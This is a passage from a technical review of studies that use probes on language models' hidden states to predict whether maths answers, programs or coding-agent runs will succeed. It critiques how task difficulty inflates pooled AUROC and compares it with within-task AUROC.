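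GPT-OSS-20B has settings for low, medium and high reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the average AUROC of their linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as reasoning increased, even though the model solved more problems. They conclude that longer reasoning makes the signal harder to read, though the results for individual datasets are less consistent.

| Test set | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
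| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average of these three | 0.782 | 0.701 | 0.637 |
| AMC, not in the average | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and the model solved 93.3% of them at the high setting, failing only two. The 0.375 is therefore very weak evidence, but it accounts for most of the fall in the average. Without AIME, the average falls from 0.81 to 0.75 and then rises to 0.77.

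The paper also claims that a small neural network partly recovers the signal at the high setting, averaging 0.76 against the linear probe's 0.64. This claim depends on the same two failures. The network did much better than the linear probe on AIME (0.858) but worse on both MATH and GSM8K.

The AMC results are stronger evidence for a decline because that test set has 2,975 problems. A decline would also be unsurprising, since the more a model works out after the prompt, the more its success depends on what happens after the researcher reads the hidden state. But the MATH results show no sign of a decline, so the effect seems to depend on the problems.

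Even imperfect predictions of success can help choose which model to run. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one probe for each of five model settings and used the probes to route each problem to the setting with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning and cost about 70% less. However, the medium setting alone reached 91.4% and cost slightly less than the router, so a similar saving was available without a probe.

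### During the reasoning

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) tested how early in the reasoning a probe can predict the outcome. Qwen3-8B attempted 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. At various points in the reasoning, David averaged the last-layer hidden states of the four most recent tokens, compressed the average to at most 128 numbers, and trained a logistic regression probe on the result. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens. The best baseline, which combined the length of the reasoning so far with the model's uncertainty about the next token, reached 0.59 after eight tokens.

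David interprets this as an early self-assessment by the model. But the model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor that knew only which group a problem came from would also do well. About 73% of the successes are easy problems and 82% of the failures are hard ones. In 59.5% of success-failure pairs the success is easy and the failure is hard, which this predictor ranks correctly. Another 35.5% are ties, because both problems come from the same group. Its AUROC is therefore

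$$0.595 + 0.5 \times 0.355 \approx 0.77$$

The probe detects more than whether a problem is easy or hard, since it scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. These scores are more realistic than 0.84, though problems within each group still differ in difficulty.

The first four tokens probably also contribute little, because the hidden state at that point depends on the whole prompt and almost no reasoning. A probe at the last token of the prompt would show whether those four tokens helped, but David does not report one. The study also stopped all responses at 512 tokens, which left 566 of the 1,500 unfinished. If unfinished responses counted as failures, the probe was partly predicting which problems need a long answer.

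In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression probe on the hidden state at the end of the complete reasoning. They used 100 MATH problems for training and 200 others for testing. The headline AUROC of 0.95 is for one model, Qwen2.5-3B. For the four other models tested this way, the scores on new problems were 0.72, 0.74, 0.81 and 0.85.

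The paper also reports cross-validated scores of up to 0.977 for larger models, but the researchers computed these on the same 100 training problems they used to choose the layer. Picking the best of many layers on so few problems can inflate the score. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the score was 0.918 in cross-validation and 0.724 on new problems.

For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe that read the hidden state after the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.79. Yuan and colleagues describe this as 98% of the performance on the full reasoning, based on a score of 0.80 at the end of the reasoning on the same 89 attempts. Their headline score for the end of the reasoning, from another sample, is 0.95, and they do not explain the difference. The first-step result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84 from the 89 attempts.

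They then trained a TF-IDF classifier on the text of the first step, which scored 0.59, and concluded that the hidden states contain information predicting failure that is absent from the text. That conclusion needs a better baseline. The hidden state depends on both the problem and the first step, but the classifier received only the first step, so some of the 0.20 gap may reflect the difficulty of the problem. A word-based classifier can also miss an error that a person would easily spot, such as a wrong sign.

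Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that hidden states gain information as an attempt proceeds. They probed provisional answers in long chains of reasoning, testing six reasoning models on three maths datasets and a set of logic questions. The probes' AUROC on new problems was generally above 0.7, although it was 0.67 for one model on logic. It exceeded 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME.

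In one experiment, a probe predicted the verdict on each provisional answer from the hidden states of R1-Distill-Llama-8B at successive points in the reasoning before that answer. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% at the halfway point and 74% just before the end, and it peaked at 79%. The prompt is the same throughout, so the improvement must come from the reasoning. However, the hidden states do not necessarily contain a judgment of that reasoning, because the probe could benefit from simple features of the changing text, such as the model repeating an earlier answer.

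Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not produce long chains of reasoning. This probe predicted success on MATH much less well than the probe on the reasoning model built from the same base. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens self-verification. The gap may also arise because a long chain contains more evidence about the answer, including the results of any checks along the way. Running both models on the same finished chains would separate these explanations.

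The probe is useful under either explanation. Zhang and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning as soon as the probe assigned a provisional answer a high enough probability of being correct, which cut token use by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy.

### Programs that are already written

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, probed models as they read prompts containing a programming task and a finished program. For each training task, the researchers computed the difference between the hidden states for a correct program and an incorrect one. They found the direction along which these differences varied most and used it to score new programs.

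The test was to pick the correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use common software libraries, using the hidden states of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave 50% to 56% accuracy. Asking the models about each program gave 24% to 41%, depending on the model and the wording of the question.

A third method, choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest probability, was right only about 5% of the time. A score this far below chance suggests a problem with the test. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the three incorrect ones came from language models. Language models apparently assign higher probability to each other's code than to the reference solutions. A probe could therefore pick the right program by recognising code that does not look machine-written,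 without detecting any errors.

One of the training sets partly controls for authorship. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues had a language model write 20 tasks, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, so authorship could not distinguish the two programs. Probes trained on these pairs scored between 12% and 33% on BigCodeBench, and two of the four were below chance. But the same kind of training gave 63% for one model on HumanEval, so authorship does not fully explain the results. The set is also very small.

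In a second experiment, the probe ranked several programs that a model had written for the same task, so the programs did not differ in authorship. On BigCodeBench, the best version of the method raised the success rate by 51.1% over the model's usual single answer, but choosing one of the programs at random raised it by 32.5%. The probe's choice was therefore about 14% more likely to be correct than a random one (1.511 / 1.325), a modest gain compared with the four-way test.

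In their 2026 robustness study, Ribeiro and colleagues tried 576 combinations of models, datasets, prompts and ways of computing the direction. On BigCodeBench, the best method averaged the hidden states over each program and used the difference between the means for correct and incorrect programs as the direction. It picked the right program 71% to 77% of the time when trained on other BigCodeBench tasks, but only 16% to 28% of the time when trained on the pairs in which one model had written both programs. The method that improved scores on the benchmark therefore did not help probes that could not learn authorship, which makes it more likely that the high scores depend on style.

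They also tried to remove such differences from the training data. They started with a correct program and made one small change, such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b`, and kept the result only if it failed the benchmark's tests. Another model then rewrote some of the faulty programs in a different style. The researchers ran each rewritten program and kept it only if it failed in the same way as before. For BigCodeBench, this produced 27,928 faulty programs and 9,585 rewritten ones.

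Probes trained on these pairs could distinguish new pairs of the same kind with high accuracy, but were no better at the original four-way test. The probes may have learned to recognise small artificial faults, which may look out of place in otherwise good code. Real models' failed attempts tend to have different faults, such as a misunderstanding of the task. The experiment did not find a general direction for code correctness.

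OPENIA and AutoProbe also use hidden states to predict whether a generated function is correct. The main difference is that AutoProbe chooses the most informative layer for each input.

### Coding agents

Silva and colleagues studied agents that edit real software over dozens of steps. They collected 22,714 runs by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. They ran the tests after every edit and trained linear probes on five of the models' layers. The probes that predicted whether the current program passes all its tests had an AUROC of up to 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna. The middle layers gave the best results, and the first layer nearly always gave the worst.

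Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50. That control does not rule out correlates of success, however, and an obvious one here is how far the run has progressed. Every task starts with a program that fails, so every hidden state before the first edit has a "fail" label. Suppose that 40% of the hidden states come from before the first edit, 30% from later programs that fail and 30% from programs that pass. A predictor that knew only whether the agent had edited anything would have an AUROC of

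$$\frac{40 + 0.5 \times 30}{70} \approx 0.79$$

These shares are invented, and the real ones may produce a lower figure. Still, finding out how much of an AUROC of 0.83 comes from the quality of the code would require comparing it with the AUROC of this kind of predictor, or testing only on hidden states from after the first edit.

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the test results of the program as it would be several steps later. The table gives approximate AUROCs for Laguna at its best layer.

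| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

One study defines the *latent programming horizon* as the distance over which prediction stays above chance, and puts it at about 25 steps. The study's interpretation is that the agents represent programs they have not yet written.

The curve could have this shape without any such foresight. Agents edit rarely, so the program a few steps from now is often the current one, and a probe for the current program will do well on both. This advantage disappears as the gap grows and more edits intervene. The probe's remaining performance should be roughly constant, because it comes from the difficulty of the task, which is the same 50 steps later. The results on SWE-bench Pro, which level off at about 0.60, fit this explanation well. Silva and colleagues could test for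 foresight by checking whether the probe beats a predictor given the current test results and how often other runs solved the task.

The probes that predicted whether code parses or compiles reached an AUROC of up to 0.78 on SWE-bench Pro but stayed below 0.60 on SWE-bench Verified, where over 92% of the labels were positive. A likely reason is that the probes had few examples of broken code to learn from, since imbalanced labels don't lower AUROC by themselves.

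### Transfer to other datasets

If a probe still works on a new dataset, it cannot be relying only on quirks of the dataset it was trained on. Transfer between similar datasets is often good. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.83 on GSM8K, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on GSM8K itself. The coding probes of Silva and colleagues lost between 0.04 and 0.09 when moved from one benchmark to the other, except for those that predicted whether the code parses, which fell to near chance.

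Probes transfer less well between different kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues' probe trained on logic questions scored 0.77 on GSM8K and 0.74 on MATH, compared with 0.82 and 0.84 for probes trained on those datasets. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.56 on logic questions, though even the probe trained on logic reached only 0.67.

Transfer can also fail within maths. The table gives results from Lugoloobi and colleagues for probes tested on MATH.

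| Model | Trained on MATH | Trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.846 | 0.794 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.739 | 0.589 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.860 | 0.656 |

The two reasoning models lose much more than the first. For GPT-OSS, this may be because it solves about 94% of GSM8K problems, which leaves the probe few failures to learn from. Those failures might also have unusual causes, such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers, and a probe trained on such failures would be of little use on hard problems.

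Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the directions learned from their smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to one another, which suggests that each probe relied largely on cues specific to its dataset. The direction learned from TriviaQA generalised best, perhaps because that dataset's questions are so varied.

A probe that transfers well between datasets may still be predicting verdicts from problem difficulty. Long problems with many conditions are hard in both GSM8K and MATH, so a probe that detects them would transfer between the two.

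### Probes and the models' own judgments

Probes usually predict verdicts better than the models do when asked. For Qwen2.5-3B, Yuan and colleagues compared several methods on 200 problems.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the reasoning | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.823 |
| Probability that the model assigns to its answer being true | 0.721 |
| Probability of the generated text | 0.676 |
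| Stated confidence | 0.674 |

The model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct reasoning and 4.55 for wrong reasoning. The model may be bad at reporting its confidence, so the evidence is too weak to support Yuan and colleagues' claim that it conceals what it knows. The probe learned from 100 labelled problems how to turn hidden states into a prediction, while the model had no comparable training in reporting confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that including twenty examples in the prompt made a model's self-assessment much better calibrated, which suggests that the format of the question matters a lot.

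Results from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the gap also depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence had an AUROC of almost exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets, the score a model would get by stating the same confidence every time. For Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence did better than the probe on simple arithmetic (0.91 against 0.84) but worse on city questions (0.69 against 0.88).

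A fairer comparison would give both methods the same labelled examples, which could be used to recalibrate the model's answers or to train the model to predict its own success. It would also include stronger models, because the advantage of probes may be smaller for models that are better at judging their own work. All of these studies used open models, because researchers need the weights to read hidden states, and most of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

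### What the controls leave open

These studies show that verdicts are *decodable*, meaning that a simple function of the hidden states predicts them on new tasks, often well. The meaning of a score depends on which other explanations the researchers tested. For each study, the last column of the table lists comparisons that are missing from the main results and could change how to interpret those results.

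| Study | Hidden state read | Comparisons reported | Comparison absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | Question text, stated confidence, other datasets | Another model's success on the same questions |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | End of the prompt | Words and length of the problem, human difficulty, other maths datasets | Another model's success on the same problems |
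| David | 4 to 512 tokens into the reasoning | Uncertainty and length, easy and hard problems separately | Probe at the end of the prompt |
| Yuan and colleagues | First step and end of the reasoning | Text of the first step, the model's own judgments, repeated attempts at one problem | Predictor that sees only the problem |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each provisional answer | Non-reasoning model, other datasets | Predictor that sees only the problem or the text |
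| Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues | End of a prompt containing a program | Probability of the code, the model's own judgments, other datasets | Four-way test with programs from one source |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | End of the prompt, or average over the program | Small controlled faults, rewritten code, other datasets | Four-way test with programs from one source |
| Silva and colleagues | Every fifth token the agent generates | Shuffled labels, other benchmark | Predictor that sees only the task or the stage of the run |

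These studies most often lack a good task-only baseline, which is a predictor that uses only the problem's text. Only the two studies that probed hidden states from the prompt included such a comparison, and in one of them the text predictor usually beat the probe on the kind of questions it was trained on. Studies that probe later hidden states need this comparison more, because they make claims about what happens during the attempt. In the table, only Yuan and colleagues address this issue directly for reasoning, by comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem.

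None of the eight studies reports its verifier's false positive and false negative rates alongside its main results, so readers can't use the formulas for label errors to estimate how much higher or lower each AUROC would be if it were measured against true success.

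## Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task

Much of the success of the probes in the previous section may come from recognising hard tasks. A stricter test is to run a model several times on the same task and check whether the probe scores the successful attempts higher than the failed ones.

### Two Django tasks

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two SWE-bench Verified tasks from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor could give every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second, and rank attempts with lower rates as more likely to succeed, without using any information from the attempt itself.

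Ten of the 20 attempts succeeded and ten failed, which makes 100 success-failure pairs.

| Success at | Failure at | Pairs | Points for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10914 | 10973 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| 10914 | 10914 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| 10973 | 10973 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| 10973 | 10914 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The total is 90 points out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. The 18 pairs from the same task are all ties, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50. Despite its high pooled AUROC, the predictor could not help anyone decide which of the ten attempts at django-10973 to keep.

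### Splitting pooled AUROC in two

Suppose the model succeeds $S_u$ times and fails $F_u$ times at task $u$. That task then supplies $S_u F_u$ same-task pairs, and their share of all success-failure pairs is

$$w = \frac{\sum_u S_u F_u}{\left(\sum_u S_u\right)\left(\sum_u F_u\right)}$$

AUROC is an average over pairs, so it splits into

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

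In the Django example, $w$ is 0.18 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82, or 0.988, which gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

Any predictor that uses only the task gives all attempts at that task the same score, so its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5. A higher value must come from something that differs between attempts. Tasks that the model always solves or always fails are excluded because they provide no pairs of one successful and one failed attempt. A task with five successes in ten attempts provides 25 such pairs, while a task with one success in ten provides nine, so the average over pairs gives more weight to tasks of medium difficulty.

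The share $w$ shrinks as a benchmark grows. If every task had the same numbers of successes and failures, $w$ would be one divided by the number of tasks, or 0.2% for 500 tasks. In practice, a model always passes or always fails many tasks, which lowers $w$ further. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report a $w$ of 0.07% for one model with ten attempts at each of 500 SWE-bench tasks.

A good detector of failing attempts and a good detector of hard tasks can get the same pooled AUROC. The 99.93% of pairs that come from different tasks don't necessarily measure difficulty, because a probe that could detect a failing attempt would also rank it below successes at other tasks. A perfect probe of this kind would score 1 both on these pairs and on pairs from the same task.

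Many probing studies use one attempt per task. A single attempt can't be both a success and a failure, so every $S_u F_u$ is zero and within-task AUROC can't be computed. Differences in task difficulty can still produce a high pooled AUROC. If a benchmark had many tasks like each of the two Django ones, with one attempt at each, the failure-rate predictor would get a pooled AUROC of about 0.90. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, therefore argues that even a high pooled score from such a study cannot show that a probe detects anything about the attempt. To show that, researchers have to test whether the probe adds something to a task-only baseline.

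The best task-only baseline is usually the model's success rate on its other attempts at the task. Because this rate leaves out the attempt being scored, it is always higher for a failure than for a success at the same task. At django-10914, for example, nine of ten attempts succeeded, so each success scores 8/9 and the failure scores 9/9. The baseline's within-task AUROC is therefore 0, although chance is still 0.5. Leaving out the scored attempt barely affects the pooled AUROC when $w$ is small.

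### An early probe on maths problems

Bulut tested for information about the attempt in three ways. The first test was preregistered, so Bulut fixed the analysis before seeing the test results. Two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, made one long attempt at each of 89 MATH problems. The baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple statistics about its text, and the model's identity. Bulut then added fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as how uncertain the model was about each next token and how quickly its hidden states changed.

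On 17 held-out problems, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 (95% confidence interval −0.054 to 0.167). When the outcome was instead whether fresh attempts limited to 4,096 tokens usually solve the problem, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.78 (interval for the change −0.213 to 0.033).

This is weak evidence that the early tokens contain nothing useful. The main result is based on 33 attempts, and the top of its interval would raise the baseline AUROC almost to 1. For Gemma, the baseline ranked all 16 attempts perfectly, so no predictor could improve on it. For Ministral, the early summaries raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76. Fifteen summaries also leave out most of what is in a hidden state.

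Bulut then tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. Using a public dataset of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems, Bulut scored each solution by the pass rate of the model's other solutions to the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other solution, so Bulut was in effect predicting that both would get the same verdict. This method reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes. It reached 0.917 on 256 attempts by Llama-3.3-70B at each of 64 questions from GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

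These figures show how much task difficulty could explain, which may be more than any particular probe detects, because no probe has access to the verdicts on other attempts. They also include some of the verifier's errors, because a wrong reference answer makes every correct solution to that problem fail.

In the third test, Bulut reconstructed David's early-prediction experiment, in which a probe had an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. Bulut used a public set of 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems, and recovered the hidden states by running the stored text through a compressed copy of the model. With eight attempts per problem, the probe's pooled AUROC after four tokens was 0.849, close to David's result. Bulut then applied the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, 5,632 attempts in all. Its average AUROC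 was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527. Its within-problem performance was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens.

The pooled score didn't last either, falling to 0.68 after eight tokens and to about 0.56 after 32. Bulut's explanation is that the hidden states just after the prompt still carry information about the problem, which fades as the model writes. This fits the previous section's objection that four tokens of reasoning add almost nothing to the prompt. The reconstruction uses a different model from David's, so it does not prove that David's probe would fail to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same problem. But it shows that a result like David's can arise without any information about the attempt.

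### The small signal that remains

A probe trained across many problems might miss a signal about the individual attempt because recognising a problem's difficulty lowers its training loss more. In a check made after the main results, Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, which removes anything constant across attempts at that problem. The within-problem AUROC was still 0.490 after four tokens. It reached 0.556 after 32 tokens (interval 0.522 to 0.588) and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that.

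Training a separate probe for each problem gave more uneven results. After four tokens, the probes for three of the 22 problems had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92, but these problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were one-sixth to one-quarter as long as the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. In the third, the lengths matched, so the probe must have detected something other than length. For the problems that the model failed most often, the probes did not separate successful attempts from failed ones.

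Early signals may be weak partly because the outcome is still undecided. Bulut also cut off the reasoning of the two small models at various points and let them continue several times, with up to 1,024 more tokens of reasoning. In 148 cases, one to three of the first four continuations succeeded. After four more continuations of each, 55 of these cases had three to five successes out of eight. In such cases the random choice of later tokens probably decides the result, so even a perfect reading of the hidden states could not predict it reliably.

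### Coding agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in four collections of agent runs, comparing a model's successful attempts only with its own failed attempts at the same task. Three of the collections record behaviour but not hidden states: 80,036 SWE-agent runs by three Llama-3 models, 67,074 SWE-rebench runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, and 6,834 LiveClawBench runs by 17 models in ten domains. For the fourth, they took ten attempts by each of two open models at 500 SWE-bench tasks from Silva and colleagues' Latent Programming Horizons collection.

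For SWE-agent, researchers trained predictors on features of the first few turns of a run, such as error messages, repeated actions and output length.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| None of the run, only the failure rate for that model and task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

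The last row, which they call a difficulty oracle, needs past verdicts on the same task. A predictor that used only the issue's text and the software project's name had a pooled AUROC of 0.60, so most of the oracle's advantage would be lost on a new task. The gap between the two measures was clearer on SWE-rebench. The pooled AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67 from the second turn to the twentieth, while the within-task AUROC stayed within 0.01 of chance.

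The researchers then tested whether hidden states contained information that the agents' behaviour did not show. They replayed the runs of Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and trained linear probes to predict the final outcome from hidden states at the end of turns 1, 3, 5 and 10. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. One Qwen setting reached 0.551 and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They estimate that the Laguna data rule out an AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a smaller signal, such as 0.53.

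The same hidden states identified which software project the agent was working on, with an AUROC of up to 1.00, so a probe could learn which projects have hard tasks. Predicting success across pooled tasks may not even require hidden states. Three simple measures of the run's length so far beat the best Laguna probe on pooled AUROC at every turn tested, though they were at chance within tasks.

These results do not overturn the findings of Silva and colleagues, whose probes predicted test results at particular steps and were not limited to the first ten turns. But the lack of early information about a run's final outcome is another reason to doubt that the probes' long-range predictions show foresight.

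### Later in the run, and in weaker agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed the same 63,657 SWE-agent runs, each at least ten turns long, and found that within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The rise in the table is therefore not due only to short runs dropping out of the later rows. For the Latent Programming Horizons runs, predictors based on behaviour were near chance at first but reached 0.656 with the whole run.

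Failures were also easier to predict for weaker agents. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, capability and within-task AUROC correlated at −0.66. The weakest model's AUROC was 0.832, and the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. The individual values are noisy because the collection has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model. However, the Llama models on SWE-agent show the same pattern, with 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter model after ten turns and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter model. Perhaps weak agents fail in visible ways, such as repeating a command that does not work, while strong agents submit a plausible but wrong fix.

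Stopping runs on an early signal helps only if it saves more than it loses, since stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes the tokens already used. To estimate how accurate the signal must be, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, with simulated monitors that could stop a run after five turns. On the Laguna runs, stopping helped only once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

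Those thresholds depend on the benchmark, the budget and the decision to stop so early. The published system FailFast–RestartSmart reportedly uses 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens, but it raises no alarms during the first 20 steps, when the signal is weakest. Difficulty was much more useful for allocating tokens in the first place. With 2 million tokens, a policy that favoured tasks likely to be solved completed an average of 162 of Qwen's tasks, compared with 53 for one that took the tasks in turn.

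### Choosing the best of several answers

In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes several answers to one question and a scoring method picks one. The question's difficulty is the same for every answer, so it cannot help the method choose. Any method that reliably beats random choice must use something that differs between the answers. This difference could be in the text or in the hidden states.

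Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a small network of about 2 million parameters to score finished maths solutions from hidden states at the end of each reasoning step. For training, the model under study wrote 64 solutions to each problem. For every pair of a correct solution with score $s_i$ and an incorrect one with score $s_j$ *at the same problem*, the penalty was

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

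The penalty is 0.31 if the correct solution scores one point higher than the incorrect one and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Adding the same amount to every score for a problem doesn't change the penalty, so the network can't reduce it by detecting how hard the problem is. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K. The last column is the accuracy after picking the highest-scoring of eight solutions.

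| Input to the scoring network | Within-task AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the solution | 0.519 | 82.2% |
| Last hidden state | 0.691 | 86.1% |
| Hidden state at each step | 0.714 | 86.3% |
| Hidden states at each step, last four layers | 0.724 | 86.9% |
| Text and hidden states | 0.707 | 86.2% |

The within-task signal is clear, but the comparison with text is unfair. The text network was trained from scratch on at most 500 problems, whereas the hidden states come from a language model that had already learned to process mathematical text. When Li and Zhu compared HSRM with a text-based reward model of 7 billion parameters, the two performed almost equally well on GSM8K, and the text-based model did better on harder problems, especially AIME. HSRM's main advantage is that it needs less computation, since it reuses hidden states the model has already computed.

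It also only slightly outperforms much simpler methods, such as choosing the shortest solution or the one the model assigned the highest probability. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, HSRM beat the best simple method in 12, tied in two and lost in two. HSRM's margin ranged from −1.6 to +2.4 percentage points and averaged 0.6. Li and Zhu picked the best simple method for each combination after seeing the results, which favours the simple methods, but the practical gain from hidden states still looks modest.

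HSRM's signal was strongest after the model had finished reasoning. With Qwen3-4B in thinking mode on MATH-500, the within-task AUROC was 0.672 when the network used the whole chain and 0.884 when it used only the final answer section. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 0.669 and 0.736. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states in the middle of the reasoning may reflect mistakes the model later corrects.

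Comparing attempts at the same task does not stop a scoring network from learning a checker's bias toward certain formats. Li and Zhu reduced this risk by using a model judge to recheck the checker's labels against the reference answers. The judge changed 7,788 of about 255,000 labels, 7,650 of them from incorrect to correct.

### Two more answer selectors

*Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CLUE, a method that needs no further training. CLUE subtracts the hidden state at the start of the reasoning from the one at the end, then compares the difference with the average for past successes and the average for past failures. On AIME 2024, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, a majority vote over 64 answers was right on 56.7% of problems, while a vote among 16 answers favoured by CLUE was right on 70.0%, a gain of four problems out of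 30. A majority vote uses only the final answers, so the gain shows that the hidden states are informative, but not that they contain more information than the reasoning text.

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) describe LiLaVe in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*. It uses decision trees to predict correctness from the hidden states at the last 16 tokens of a solution, then averages the predictions. They remark that AUROC is directly related to performance at best-of-n selection. That holds for within-task AUROC, but they define theirs over randomly chosen correct and incorrect examples, which may come from different tasks. A predictor that detected only task difficulty could therefore score well on their measure and still do no better than chance at choosing among answers to the same task.

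Their results by position are somewhat concerning. The signal was strongest near the end of the solution, but on MATH it was also well above chance at the first few tokens, where a probe has little information beyond the problem itself.

Some of LiLaVe's proposed uses would work even if its scores reflected only how hard a problem is. In *conditional majority voting*, the model writes one answer and generates more only if LiLaVe gives the first a low score. Limiting extra attempts to hard problems can save tokens even if LiLaVe can't tell a good attempt at a problem from a bad one. A gain from this strategy is therefore weaker evidence of that ability than a gain from best-of-n selection.

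### Two answers to one logic question

The best evidence for an early within-task signal comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026). Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The tasks were synthetic logic questions that list facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A truth-table program computed the correct answers.

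The probe used hidden states averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response, and Kirin excluded responses that had stated an answer by then. On a first set of questions, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote. Kirin then tested 1,164 further questions with a better baseline that included facts about the question, such as its length and the number of rule applications required. This baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the probe's advantage across questions was no longer clear.

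However, the probe usually scored correct answers higher than incorrect answers to the same question, which question difficulty cannot explain. It did so in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The rate was 71% across all 237 pairs when each answer was scored by a probe that had not trained on its question. On the first set of questions, it was 68% of 209 pairs.

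The visible text may explain these results. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model, to predict correctness from the prompt and the same 48 tokens. It was right in 72% of the held-out pairs, which was not clearly different from the probe. A much simpler classifier based on words and word fragments was right in 75%. So on this set, the hidden states provided no measurable advantage over the text. On the first set, the probe beat DeBERTa by about 10 points on all the pairs, but did not clearly beat it on the held-out ones.

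The signal also tracks how soon the model commits to an answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect response stated its answer earlier than the correct one did. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. Kirin suggests that the model may be rushing to a wrong answer, which would fit Bulut's finding that failed attempts at two maths problems were unusually short. Kirin made the timing comparison after seeing the main result, so it needs a new test.

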